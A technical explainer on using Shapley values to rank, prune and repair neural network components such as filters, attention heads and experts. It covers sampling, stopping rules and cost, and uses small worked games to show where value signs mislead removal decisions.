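# Pruning and Repairing Neural Networks with Shapley Values

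## What it means to prune or repair a network by Shapley value

A trained neural network has many parts that an engineer can switch off separately, such as single neurons, the channels of an image classifier, the attention heads of a language model, or entire layers. Some parts account for most of the network's performance, many contribute almost nothing, and a few make the output worse. The Shapley value distinguishes them by measuring each part's average effect on performance over many partial versions of the network, each with a different selection of parts switched on. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953, in cooperative game theory, to divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants.

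Engineers use the resulting ranking to prune or repair the network. Pruning removes the parts with the lowest values so that the network takes less memory and runs faster, and it succeeds when performance barely drops. Repair removes a few parts to improve the network in a specific way, such as making it less biased between groups of people or more accurate in a language it handles badly.

### Components and their removal

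A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through a simple function and sends one number to the next layer. The usual function, ReLU, outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the counterpart of a neuron is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides over the image. Its output is a channel, a map of where in the image the filter responds. Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain attention heads, several in each layer, which run in parallel. For each word or word fragment in a text, a head computes how relevant every other word is to it and mixes in information from those words in proportion. Some large models also have experts, parallel sub-networks of which only a few run on any given word. A component is any part of a network that can be turned on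 or off as a unit, including all of these parts and whole layers.

Removing a component in a Shapley calculation means replacing its output with a constant and leaving all other weights unchanged. The simplest constant is zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, instead use a filter's mean output over a set of validation images, which stops information from flowing through the filter but keeps the average strength of the signal that reaches later layers. They do not retrain after a removal, because fine-tuning every partial network would take far too much computation. The Shapley value therefore describes how the network performs without the component when the remaining weights stay fixed, and the same network might perform much better if those weights were retrained.

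Pruning for size then permanently deletes the component. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, explain why people delete whole neurons or filters rather than individual weights. Deleting individual weights leaves scattered gaps in a weight matrix, which save storage but do little to speed up the network on ordinary hardware. Deleting a neuron removes its row of weights and every weight in the next layer that is applied to its output, so the matrices shrink and require less arithmetic. The usual procedure is to train a large network, rank its components, delete the lowest and fine-tune what remains, often one layer at a time.

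Ghorbani and Zou repair a network by switching off filters without retraining it afterwards. This is quick, and it suits someone who has the network but little of its training data. They treat the score as a black box that takes a network and returns a number, which could be accuracy, loss or the disparity in performance between groups of people. The same filter can have a high Shapley value for accuracy and a bad one for disparity.

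When fine-tuning follows pruning, a mistake near the bottom of the Shapley ranking does little damage. Repair has no fine-tuning step to correct such mistakes, and it depends on finding the few components that actually harm the score.

### The value and its four properties

A component's leave-one-out effect, the drop in performance when it alone is removed, is a misleading score when components back each other up. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both look useless, and an engineer who removes both on that basis loses the function. Ghorbani and Zou give another example, a pair of neurons that helps performance when both are present or both are absent and hurts it when only one is present. Removing single components from the complete network can't reveal this pattern.

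Shapley's answer is to test the component in every possible company. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ components, let a coalition $S$ be the components left switched on, and let $v(S)$ be the score of that partial network. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket is component $i$'s marginal contribution, the change in the score when it joins coalition $S$. The fraction is a weight. If we start with every component off and turn them on one at a time, the fraction is the share of the $n!$ possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when $i$ comes on, taken over all those orders. For the two redundant heads, whichever comes on first brings the whole improvement and the other brings none,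 so each gets half the credit.

With $n$ components there are $2^n$ coalitions. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact calculation at 15 to 20 units, so for real networks people estimate the average from a sample of random orders.

Four properties recommend this formula over the many other ways to share out credit:

- Null player: a component that changes the score of no coalition has a value of zero, so an engineer can delete it at no cost. The reverse does not hold, since a component that helps some coalitions and hurts others can also average out at zero.
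- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every coalition have the same value, and the ranking gives no reason to cut one before the other.
- Linearity: if the score is the sum of two scores, a component's value is the sum of its values on each. Someone pruning for several test sets can measure them separately and add up, which Ghorbani and Zou suggest for hospitals that may not share patients' data.
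- Efficiency: the values add up to the gap between the score of the complete network and the score with everything off, so each value is a share of a known total, in the units of the score.

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, set out Shapley's theorem that no other way of assigning values has all four properties. Shapley proved it for superadditive games, in which two separate groups never lose by joining. Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, extended it to all games, so it holds for accuracy, loss or any other score. Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, concluded that the properties could not be derived for accuracy because accuracy is not superadditive, but Dubey's extension does not require superadditivity.

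The guarantee covers how to divide credit, though, which is a different problem from choosing what to cut. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how well Shapley values guide that choice and where they fall short.

### A network with four units

Ancona and colleagues built a network that computes the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), from four ReLU units. Unit A adds half of x₂ − x₁ to the output when x₂ is larger, and unit B adds half of x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger. Unit C always adds half of x₁ + x₂. Half the sum plus half the difference equals the larger number, so the output is exact. Unit D has an outgoing weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output. With inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10, the mean squared error is 0 for the complete network and 50 with all the units off.

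The network is simple enough that we can tell how much each part matters. D is useless, A and B matter equally, and C matters more than either because A and B are each active on only half the inputs. Ancona and colleagues checked four common importance scores against these requirements, and each score failed at least one.

The weight norm, which sums the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights, gives D a positive score. It also gives A and B different scores, because their incoming weights differ in size and the norm ignores the outgoing weights that compensate for the difference. A score based on how often a unit is active, known as APoZ (average percentage of zeros), also fails to identify D, because D can be active often without affecting anything.

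The other two scores use the gradient, the slope of the loss as a unit's output changes. Sensitivity is the average size of that slope. The Taylor score is the absolute value of the slope times the unit's output, a rough estimate of how much removing the unit would change the loss. Both scores measure a unit's influence on the loss itself, so they correctly give D zero. But they also give A, B and C zero, because the network already makes no errors and the squared error is therefore at its minimum, where the slope is zero. The gradient only describes the effect of very small changes, so it can miss the effect of switching a unit off completely.

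Now the Shapley values, counting a reduction in loss as positive. Switching on A lowers the loss by 10.42 if C is still off and by 2.08 if C is already on, and it makes no difference whether B or D is on. C comes before A in half of all orders, so A's value is the midpoint, 6.25. The same arithmetic for the other units gives this table:

| Unit | Rise in loss when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
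| A | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| B | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| C | 29.17 | 37.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 33.33 | 50 |

The Shapley values meet every requirement and add up to the full loss gap of 50. The leave-one-out effects rank the units in the same order here, but they leave a third of the gap unexplained. This is because errors in the same direction compound when squared, and removing a single unit never shows this.

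The table also shows that Shapley values can poorly predict the damage from a particular cut. Removing A and B together raises the loss by 4.17, but their Shapley values add up to 12.5. A Shapley value is an average over many possible networks, and five sixths of each of these two values comes from coalitions in which C is missing and the network is badly broken. Pruning only A and B leaves C in place.

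### Why the sign matters

None of these units is harmful, but suppose we change the example so that D subtracts 1 from every output. The complete network now has a loss of 1, and removing D brings it back to 0. The Taylor score is 2 for D, 1.67 each for A and B, and 10 for C. An engineer who prunes the lowest-scoring units first would delete A and B, which the network needs, and keep D, which increases the loss. D's Shapley value is −7.67, the lowest of the four, so pruning by Shapley value would remove it first.

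Weight norms, activity rates and the usual gradient scores estimate how much a component matters, but not whether it helps. Weight norms and activity rates are never negative, and the usual gradient scores drop the sign by taking the absolute value at the last step. A gradient that keeps its sign can indicate both. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) describes how to do this for attention heads by multiplying each head's output by an adjustable gate and computing how the loss responds to the gate. If turning the head up lowers the loss, the head is supportive, and if it raises the loss, the head is potentially harmful. The absolute value of the same quantity gives a stable map of importance but doesn't distinguish the two kinds of head. Signed scores are therefore not unique to Shapley values. The Shapley value adds a measure of what happens when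 a component is removed completely, in combination with other removals.

Those other removals can also mislead. If D adds 1 to every output instead of subtracting it, the complete network is again off by 1 and again improves when D is removed, but D's Shapley value is now +5.67. This is because partial networks tend to produce outputs that are too low, so adding 1 improves most of them. A negative Shapley value and an improvement on removal from the complete network usually occur together, but one doesn't guarantee the other, so anyone planning a repair has to test the actual removal.

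When the score measures a fault, such as an error rate or a disparity between groups, a positive value instead means the component makes the fault worse.

Ancona and colleagues looked for harmful units in untrained networks with random weights. Each network had two hidden layers of 2,048 units. They estimated every unit's Shapley value from 10,000 training images, then deleted the units with a negative average and left the other weights unchanged. Accuracy rose from about 10%, which is chance level, to 50.01% on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 23.25% on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) in the best of the pruned networks. The sign of the value is clearly informative, since selecting units by it improved accuracy without any training. However, random networks contain many harmful units that training is meant to remove, so this result doesn't show that trained networks contain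 them too.

In trained networks the negative values seem to be small. Stier (2024), in *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, proved that when the score lies between 0 and 1, no Shapley value in a network of n components can fall below −(n−1)/n, which is close to −1 for any sizeable network. Stier also observed that measured values almost never come near that bound. A large negative value would require a component that sharply lowers the score of nearly every coalition it joins, and adding parts to a network seldom makes it much worse. This complicates repair, because a small negative estimate is hard to distinguish from a small positive one.

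Averaging Shapley values over inputs can also hide a unit's importance. Ancona and colleagues noted that earlier pruning work had got better results from absolute values than from signed ones, and they found a likely reason. The same unit often had a large positive value on some images and a large negative one on others, so its average could be near or below zero even though the network depended on it for many inputs. They therefore ranked units by the mean plus twice the standard deviation across inputs, which counts a unit as harmful only when its value is negative fairly consistently. A signed average is better evidence than an unsigned one, but a negative average alone does not show that a component is bad for the network as a whole.

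### How the method developed

The leave-one-out test came first. Stier and colleagues trace it to Mozer's skeletonization method, which the 2024 thesis dates to 1989 and which compared the training error with and without a part. Keinan and colleagues introduced the Shapley value in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), to work out which elements of a living or artificial network perform which function. Pruning followed a decade later. Coelho, Maia and Sandes (2014), in *Use of shapley value for selecting centres in RBF neural regressors*, ranked the hidden units of one special type of network. A few months afterwards, Leon (2014), in *Optimizing neural network topology using Shapley value*, pruned network elements by value and fine-tuned after each cut, on problems so small that four hidden neurons were enough. Stier and colleagues moved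 to image and text classification and compared the values with weight norms and random choice. In 2020 Ancona and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds for signed values, while Ghorbani and Zou estimated values for all 17,216 filters of a large image classifier, Inception-v3, and proposed using them for repair. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied the idea to transformers, removing attention heads that hurt particular languages. Recent work on large models often ranks bigger pieces, which leaves fewer to measure. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective*, rank experts, and *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) ranks the layers of language models, using a small auxiliary network to predict how each combination of layers would perform. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025),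 in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, return to individual units, using the 2004 method to map each one's contribution to every pixel or word fragment of the output.

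## Measuring each component well enough to know its sign

A repair removes the components that make the score worse, so an engineer has to estimate each Shapley value accurately enough to know its sign. The values are small and the samples are noisy, so this can take evaluating thousands of partial networks per component. Before sampling, the engineer has to choose the components, a way to remove them and a score.

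### Choosing components and switching them off

Held and Yang looked for heads that hurt particular languages in XLM-R Base, a multilingual transformer with 144 attention heads, which they had fine-tuned on English examples only. They gave every head a gate, a number $G_h$ that multiplies the head's output. The combined output of the $N_h$ heads in one layer is then

$$\text{MHAtt}(x,q)=\sum_{h=1}^{N_h} G_h\,\text{Att}_h(x,q)$$

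where $x$ is the text and $q$ is the position in it that the layer is working on. A gate of 1 leaves the head as it was, and a gate of 0 removes it. A coalition is a list of 144 ones and zeros, so testing a new one means changing the list and running the model again.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used the same gates on two English transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, to find the heads that handle particular points of grammar. They warn that an output of zero is outside the model's training distribution, so part of the measured damage may come from the unusual input to later layers rather than from the missing head. Fixing a filter at its mean output, as Ghorbani and Zou do, reduces this problem. The engineer should use the same constant for the final removal as for the measurement, because the measured value applies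 only to that replacement.

Larger components need their own definition of removal. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) treats each transformer layer as two components, the attention part and the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. A skip connection adds each part's input to its output, so removing a part lets its input pass through unchanged. Dixit and colleagues remove an expert by leaving its contribution out of the computation.

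Smaller components are harder to measure because the values add up to a fixed total, so the average value shrinks as the network is divided into more components. On one of Held and Yang's tasks, which has three possible answers, XLM-R answers 84.1% of English test questions correctly. If turning off all 144 heads would reduce the model to guessing, their values add up to about 0.51 and average 0.0035. Inception-v3's accuracy of 74%, spread over 17,216 filters, averages about 0.00004 per filter.

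### How the score sets the meaning of the sign

Held and Yang score a set of heads by its accuracy on 512 examples in the target language, minus the accuracy with all heads off. The subtraction makes the empty coalition score zero and cancels out of every marginal contribution. A head with a negative Shapley value lowers accuracy on average.

The same holds for the score that Ghorbani and Zou used to look for unfair filters. They had trained SqueezeNet, a small image classifier with 2,976 filters, to tell gender from photographs of celebrities. The score was its accuracy on PPB, a set of faces with equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men. This is an average over the four groups and doesn't measure the gap between them. A filter that raises accuracy by 2 points for three groups and lowers it by 4 points for the fourth still raises the average by half a point, so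 its value would be positive. An engineer worried about one group can use that group's accuracy as a separate score.

In their work on adversarial attacks the sign is reversed. The attacker makes tiny changes to an image so that Inception-v3 gives it a randomly chosen wrong label, and the score is

$$v = \text{attack success rate} - \text{accuracy on clean images}$$

A filter with a high positive value helps the attacker, hurts clean accuracy or does both, so the engineer removes filters from the top of the ranking. By linearity, each value is the filter's contribution to the attack minus its contribution to clean accuracy. A filter that adds 0.01 to both gets a value of zero, although it matters to both. The rank correlation between these values and the values for clean accuracy alone was only 0.3, so changing the score changes the order considerably.

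Using a loss as the score can cause confusion about the sign, because a lower loss is better. Ancona and colleagues report a positive value for a unit that reduces the loss, but putting the loss directly into the Shapley formula gives such a unit a negative value. The sign is easy to check, because the contributions along any complete order add up exactly to the score of the full network minus the score of the empty one, as the scores in between cancel. If the score is accuracy and the sum is negative for a network that works, the program has the sign reversed.

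### Sampling random orders

Held and Yang's procedure for one language runs as follows:

1. Put the 144 heads in a random order.
2. Measure the accuracy of the complete network on the 512 examples.
3. Switch the heads off one at a time in that order and measure accuracy after each. The drop at each step is one sample of that head's marginal contribution, and a rise counts as a negative contribution.
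4. Abandon the order once fewer than half of the heads remain.
5. Update each head's average and the confidence interval around it, and stop measuring any head whose interval excludes zero.
6. Draw a new order and repeat.

Switching heads off one at a time, starting from the complete network, gives the same contributions as switching them on in the reverse order. Without truncation (step 4) and early stopping (step 5), the averages would be unbiased estimates of the Shapley values. Both save a great deal of computation, but truncation changes the quantity the engineer is estimating, and early stopping limits what the engineer can conclude from the result.

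### What truncation changes

Ghorbani and Zou introduced truncation for networks that break after losing a small share of their filters. Inception-v3 stops working after it loses about 10% of its filters at random, and SqueezeNet after about 20%. Removing more filters from a broken network barely changes its accuracy, so Ghorbani and Zou stop evaluating once accuracy falls below a threshold and record a contribution of zero for each remaining filter. They set the threshold at 20% for Inception-v3 and 60% for SqueezeNet, whose task has only two possible answers. Truncation barely changes the Shapley values and cuts the computation by about a factor of ten.

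Held and Yang cut every order at half of the heads, regardless of accuracy, to avoid choosing a threshold for each dataset. A network with half of its heads may still work, in which case the skipped contributions are not zero. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of coalition that a head can join, from 0 to 143 other heads, but the truncated average leaves out sizes 0 to 71 and weights the rest equally. Held and Yang acknowledge that this biases their estimates towards a head's effect when most of the network is present.

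Truncated values are semivalues, averages that weight a component's marginal contributions by coalition size alone. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) states that all semivalues satisfy null player, symmetry and linearity, but only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency. Truncated values therefore no longer add up to the network's total performance. Each head falls in the measured half of an order half of the time, so the values add up to twice the average accuracy gap between the complete network and a random half of it. Held and Yang criticise gradient scores for failing efficiency, which their own truncated values also fail.

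This loss matters little for choosing heads. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) describes efficiency as a normalisation that people often regard as redundant when they only need a ranking, and cites experiments in which other semivalues often worked better than the Shapley value.

Truncation can even help a repair, because it concentrates on networks close to the one the engineer will keep. In the version of the four-unit network where unit D adds 1 to every output, D harms the complete network, but its full Shapley value is 5.67, slightly above the 5.42 of each of the useful units A and B. If we count only coalitions in which at least two units remain on, D's value falls to 1.22 and those of A and B fall to 2.08 each. D then ranks last, as it should, although its value is still positive.

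Zhang and colleagues, who removed at most four layer parts at a time, say that leaving out small coalitions inflates the values but keeps their order accurate. This is true if every skipped contribution is close to zero, because dropping zeros from the averages scales all the values by the same factor. In the four-unit example network, however, the skipped contributions are large and the order changes.

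Held and Yang compared truncated, early-stopped estimates of the Shapley values with plain Monte Carlo estimates by removing heads in order of estimated value. The network kept an average of 1.6 points more accuracy across all levels of pruning with the truncated, early-stopped estimates. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of truncation from that of early stopping.

An engineer who wants to favour large coalitions without a sharp cut-off can use Beta Shapley values, which have two parameters, α and β. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) gives their weights. They equal ordinary Shapley values when both parameters are 1, and raising β alone shifts the weight towards larger coalitions. With α = 1 and β = 3, the average coalition contains three quarters of the other heads, about the same as with Held and Yang's cut-off.

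### Knowing when the sign is settled

Held and Yang stop measuring a head when its estimated value is further from zero than the possible error in the estimate. For the size of that error they use the empirical Bernstein bound, in the form given by Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*. After $t$ samples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le \sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{t}}+\frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t}$$

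Here $\hat\mu$ is the sample mean, $\mu$ is the true value, $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the samples, and $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of a single contribution. The first term shrinks when the samples vary less. The second doesn't depend on their values, and it allows for rare, large contributions that have not yet been sampled.

Held and Yang set R = 1 and δ = 0.1. The logarithm of 30 is 3.40, so the second term is 10.2/t. Suppose a head's value is −0.005, a loss of about two and a half answers in 512. Even if every sample were exactly −0.005, the engineer would need 10.2/0.005, or about 2,040 samples, to establish the sign. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the engineer would need about 2,570.

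These counts are too low for a strict guarantee, because R should be 2. A contribution is the difference between two accuracies, each between 0 and 1, so it can range from −1 to 1. Held and Yang justify R = 1 on the grounds that the worst possible accuracy is zero, and Fekete and Bjerva reuse their settings. Ghorbani and Zou also use R = 1, although they allow that a removal could lower or raise accuracy by up to 100%. The table gives the number of samples for R = 1 and R = 2, assuming that the estimate has settled at the true value.

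| Value of the head | R = 1, no variation | R = 1, standard deviation 0.02 | R = 2, no variation | R = 2, standard deviation 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 205 | 220 | 409 | 430 |
| −0.01 | 1,020 | 1,200 | 2,040 | 2,290 |
| −0.005 | 2,040 | 2,570 | 4,080 | 4,800 |
| −0.001 | 10,200 | 17,000 | 20,400 | 29,300 |

The attack score runs from −1 to 1, so the difference between two scores can run from −2 to 2, which makes the strict range 4. Determining the sign of a value of 0.005 then takes at least 8,160 samples.

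An ordinary 90% confidence interval, which assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, can give the wrong sign when a component has a large effect in only a few coalitions. For a value of −0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the interval would exclude zero after only 44 samples. But suppose a head lowers accuracy by 0.005 in 98% of coalitions and prevents a drop of 0.5 in the other 2%. Its true value is about +0.005, yet there is a 41% chance that 44 samples include none of the rare coalitions, which would make the head look consistently harmful.

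### What the stopping rule does not guarantee

The bound holds for a number of samples fixed in advance, so checking it after every sample and stopping at the first success gives many chances to be wrong. Mnih and colleagues, who list deciding the sign of an average as one use for their method, divide δ among the checks so that the chances of error add up to at most δ. They also suggest checking less often, for example each time the number of samples grows by 10%. With their default settings and R = 1, a head whose samples all equal −0.005 then takes about 7,100 samples instead of 2,040.

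If each of the 144 heads' intervals has a 10% chance of missing the true value, the guarantee allows about 14 misses on average. Using the correct range of 2 and dividing δ by 144 to account for the number of heads raises the requirement to about 20,000 samples per head, ten times the original figure.

In practice, the rule seems to work better than its guarantee implies. Held and Yang found the same set of negative heads in three separate runs. Ghorbani and Zou concluded that the bound is pessimistic after their early-stopped values for SqueezeNet had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the values from a much longer run. The settings in use are a reasonable stopping rule, but they don't justify reporting 90% certainty about every sign. The interval also accounts only for the random choice of orders, so a different set of 512 examples could give a different sign.

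Newer intervals stay valid no matter when or how often one checks them. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) reviews several, including Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's version of the empirical Bernstein method. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) tested another on the related task of estimating an average to a given relative accuracy, where it needed 14% to 34% fewer samples than the next best method.

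Whichever interval the engineer uses, a head with a value of exactly zero never meets the stopping rule, so a run needs a maximum number of samples and a third category for heads whose sign is still unknown. The rule also stops sampling a head as soon as its interval excludes zero, when the true value could still be anywhere from almost zero to twice the estimate. The ranking of the stopped heads is therefore rough, and an engineer who needs to know which is the worst has to keep sampling.

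Ghorbani and Zou want the 100 filters with the highest values, so they stop sampling a filter once its interval excludes the 100th highest value. On SqueezeNet, this took 8.7% of the samples the plain method needed. It can show that a filter belongs in the top 100 without determining the signs of most others. Held and Yang used zero as the threshold instead, which suits repair better.

### What it costs

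For XLM-R, taking 2,040 samples for each of 144 heads requires about 294,000 evaluations of a partial network, each on 512 examples. At one second per evaluation, that takes 3.4 days, which is consistent with Held and Yang's report of several days on a single GPU. They also count the elementary arithmetic operations (FLOPs), giving about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ for ranking the heads by gradient and 3.3 × 10¹⁶ for the Shapley values, roughly a hundred times as many. The second figure looks too low, because their GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti, can perform about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations per second and at full speed would finish in about 40 minutes. The reported several days are therefore a safer basis for planning.

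Doubling the number of components halves their average value, so each component needs at least twice as many samples, and the total number of evaluations at least quadruples. At R = 1, determining the sign of an average Inception-v3 filter would take about 237,000 samples. Ghorbani and Zou ran 3,000 orders, which took 21 hours on 100 12-core machines. This was enough to find the few filters with large values, but not nearly enough to determine the signs of ordinary ones.

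Dixit and colleagues took just under nine days on one A100 GPU to measure the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B with 1,000 random orders. With 1,000 samples, the Bernstein bound gives an uncertainty of at least ±0.01, even at R = 1. Models this large are one reason to measure whole layers, where a surrogate network can predict most of the scores.

Pruning with less concern for signs can take far less computation. Ancona and colleagues used five random orders and 100 images, and needed 4 to 22 seconds per layer of VGG16, an image classifier with 15 million weights. Because they compared units only within a layer, they could store that layer's output and rerun just the layers after it. Five samples give little evidence about the sign of a single unit's Shapley value. The bound also doesn't apply to their score without a further assumption, because a loss has no fixed maximum and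 so no known range.

To reduce the computation a repair needs, Held and Yang advise ranking the heads by gradient first, then computing Shapley values only for the heads the output is sensitive to, to learn their sign. The number of evaluations falls less than the number of heads, because an isolated head needs two evaluations, one with it and one without. Along a full order, consecutive heads share a score, so each new evaluation yields one contribution. A shortlist of 30 heads at 2,040 samples each takes about 122,000 evaluations, 58% fewer than for all 144.

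Held and Yang accept that this screening may miss some harmful heads, though they expect it to find the worst. The four-unit network showed that a gradient near zero doesn't prove a component is unimportant. Adding a few randomly chosen heads to the shortlist would give the engineer some idea of how much the screening misses.

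## Deciding which components to remove

A component with a negative Shapley value can still be useful in the complete network. Held and Yang remove all components with negative values because, in their view, "negative values soundly mark interfering heads where removal will improve performance". They infer this from the properties that make the Shapley value a fair division of credit, but none of those properties concerns the effect of removing a component from the complete network.

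A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so a negative value means that some version of the network, though not necessarily the complete one, would do better without the component. Of the 144 coalition sizes that count equally towards a head's value in XLM-R, only the largest involves the complete network. If removing a head from the complete network lowers accuracy by 4 points, this adds only 4/144, or 0.028 points, to the head's Shapley value. The value is still negative if including the head lowers accuracy by an average of 0.03 points at the other 143 sizes. Held and Yang's truncation, which leaves out the smaller half of the sizes, raises the complete network's share only to 1/72.

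### Three small games

In game theory, a game is a set of players together with a score for every coalition. Three games with the components A, D and E show how values and removals can disagree. A is essential in all of them, meaning that the score is 0 without it. D can therefore change the score only when A is already on, and its Shapley value is

$$\phi_D=\frac{v(AD)-v(A)}{6}+\frac{v(ADE)-v(AE)}{3}$$

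In one of the six possible orders, D is added when only A is present, and in two it is added when both A and E are present. In the other three, D comes before A and changes nothing. E's value follows from the same formula with D and E swapped.

| Game | v(A) | v(AD) | v(AE) | v(ADE) | Value of D | Value of E | Change if D goes | Change if both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 60 | 40 | 68 | 72 | −2 | 12 | −4 | −12 |
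| Overshoot | 60 | 70 | 70 | 62 | −1 | −1 | +8 | −2 |
| Shared fault | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 | −1.67 | −1.67 | 0 | +10 |

The correction game is a counterexample to Held and Yang's claim. In this game, D produces a misleading signal that E corrects. D lowers the score by 20 points when E is off and raises it by 4 when E is on. Its Shapley value is −20/6 + 4/3 = −2, yet removing it from the complete network lowers the score from 72 to 68.

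In the overshoot game, D and E both push the output in the right direction, but together they push it too far. Removing either one alone raises the score from 62 to 70. Both have negative values, so an engineer who removes components based only on the sign of their values removes both, which lowers the score to 60.

The Shapley value works better than leave-one-out effects in the shared-fault game. D and E introduce the same error, and either one is enough to do all the damage. Removing only one changes nothing, so both have leave-one-out effects of zero. Their Shapley values reveal the problem because they include the orders in which one is added before the other and introduces the error. Removing both raises the score from 60 to 70.

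The gap between value and removal effect comes from interaction between D and E. Let $L=v(ADE)-v(AE)$ be what D adds to the complete network, and let $I$ be the amount by which E's presence raises D's contribution, so that $I=L-[v(AD)-v(A)]$. Then

$$\phi_D=\frac{L}{2}-\frac{I}{6}$$

Without interaction, D's value is half of L and has the right sign. If D is useful, its value has the wrong sign whenever the interaction I is more than three times L. This happens in the correction game, where L is 4 and I is 24.

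An engineer can measure L directly by switching off each of XLM-R's 144 heads in turn. This takes 145 evaluations, including one of the complete network. At one second per evaluation, that is under three minutes, compared with 3.4 days for the Shapley values. The direct measurements show whether removing any one head helps on the examples tested. Shapley values are worth computing to look for combinations like the shared fault, which removing heads one at a time can't reveal.

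### Why a fair division need not pick the best set

Several critics of Shapley values have argued that dividing credit and choosing a subset are different problems. Most of them write about a model's input features, but the formula is the same for components. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a Shapley value averages many contributions, and the effect of any one change is only one of them, so the value doesn't show what a particular action will do. They write that Shapley values may not directly answer questions such as whether accuracy would improve without a certain feature.

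One example is a model that multiplies its inputs together. If the inputs are independent and average zero, the score is zero unless every input is present, and all the inputs get equal Shapley values regardless of their size. A network of 144 components would have the same structure if removing any one of them reduced its score to zero. Each component would then get only 0.7% of the score, even though the network needs all of them.

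In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) ask why a measure of importance should depend on how a feature behaves in submodels, most of which predict badly. They recommend a slightly modified leave-one-out effect, which takes little compute and can be read clearly as the rise in error when a feature is dropped. Their question applies even more strongly to networks that stop working after losing a tenth of their filters. But Verdinelli and Wasserman also acknowledge that a feature's leave-one-out effect is zero when another feature duplicates it, and the shared-fault game shows how this harms a repair.

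*Pruning and Repairing Neural Networks with Shapley Values* also describes Shapley values as an additive approximation to the score, in which a partial network's predicted score is the sum of its components' values. Removing every component with a negative value maximises the predicted score, so it gives the best network only if the network with the highest predicted score also has the highest real score. In the overshoot game, A is worth 64 and D and E are worth −1 each. The predicted scores are 64 for A alone and 63 for A with either D or E, but the real scores are 60 and 70.

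The overshoot game also shows that fairness can prevent a cut-off on Shapley values from selecting the best network. The best network contains exactly one of D and E, but symmetry requires them to have equal values, so any cut-off keeps both or removes both. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that selection methods return a best coalition instead of dividing credit, so Shapley's properties don't apply to them directly. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses other small counterexamples to argue that the axioms can work against the aims of selection.

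*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for choosing training data. For any list of Shapley values and two partial sets, there are two games that have those values but differ in which set scores higher. So someone who knows only the values, and nothing about the kind of game, can't guarantee a better choice than random guessing.

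Their example can be adapted to two networks, each with three components that all have a Shapley value of 1/3. In the first network, each component contributes a separate third of the score, so removing any one of them lowers the score by a third. In the second, components 1 and 2 both contribute the same two thirds, and component 3 contributes the rest. Removing only component 1 therefore doesn't change the score, while removing only component 3 still lowers it by a third.

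This is a worst case over all possible games, and an engineer with a working network knows more than its Shapley values. Wang and colleagues also identify games in which the ranking picks the best set of a given size. In one, items are either good or bad, and swapping a bad item for a good one never lowers the score, whatever other items are present. Another is the class of monotonically transformed modular functions, in which each item has a fixed weight and the score depends only on the sum of the weights, never falling as that sum rises.

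The shared-fault game belongs to this class. If A has a weight of 10 and D and E each have a weight of −1, the sums put the coalitions in the right order. The correction and overshoot games don't belong, because D raises the score in one coalition and lowers it in another, which no fixed weight can do. Wang and colleagues found that the closer the real scores are to such a function, the better Shapley values select data. An engineer could try the same check on a network by fitting the weights to some of the thousands of partial networks scored during sampling, then predicting the scores of the rest. A poor fit would suggest that the components interact too much for a ranking to be reliable.

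### Comparing the decision rules

Held and Yang remove every head whose Shapley value is below zero with high confidence, so the engineer doesn't have to decide how many heads to remove. On the three-answer task, this rule removed between 4 and 9 heads, depending on the language. Accuracy on separate test questions rose in all 15 languages, and the rise was statistically significant in 12. The rule can therefore work well in practice, though it isn't guaranteed to.

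However, this result concerns whole sets of heads. Removing a set can raise accuracy even if one of its heads was useful, as long as the others did enough harm. A gain also doesn't prove that the Shapley values identified the right heads, because removing random heads can help too. When Held and Yang applied the rule to labelling parts of speech in Chinese, removing the 18 heads with negative values raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, but removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3% on average, so only the difference of 7.3 points can be attributed to choosing heads by their values.

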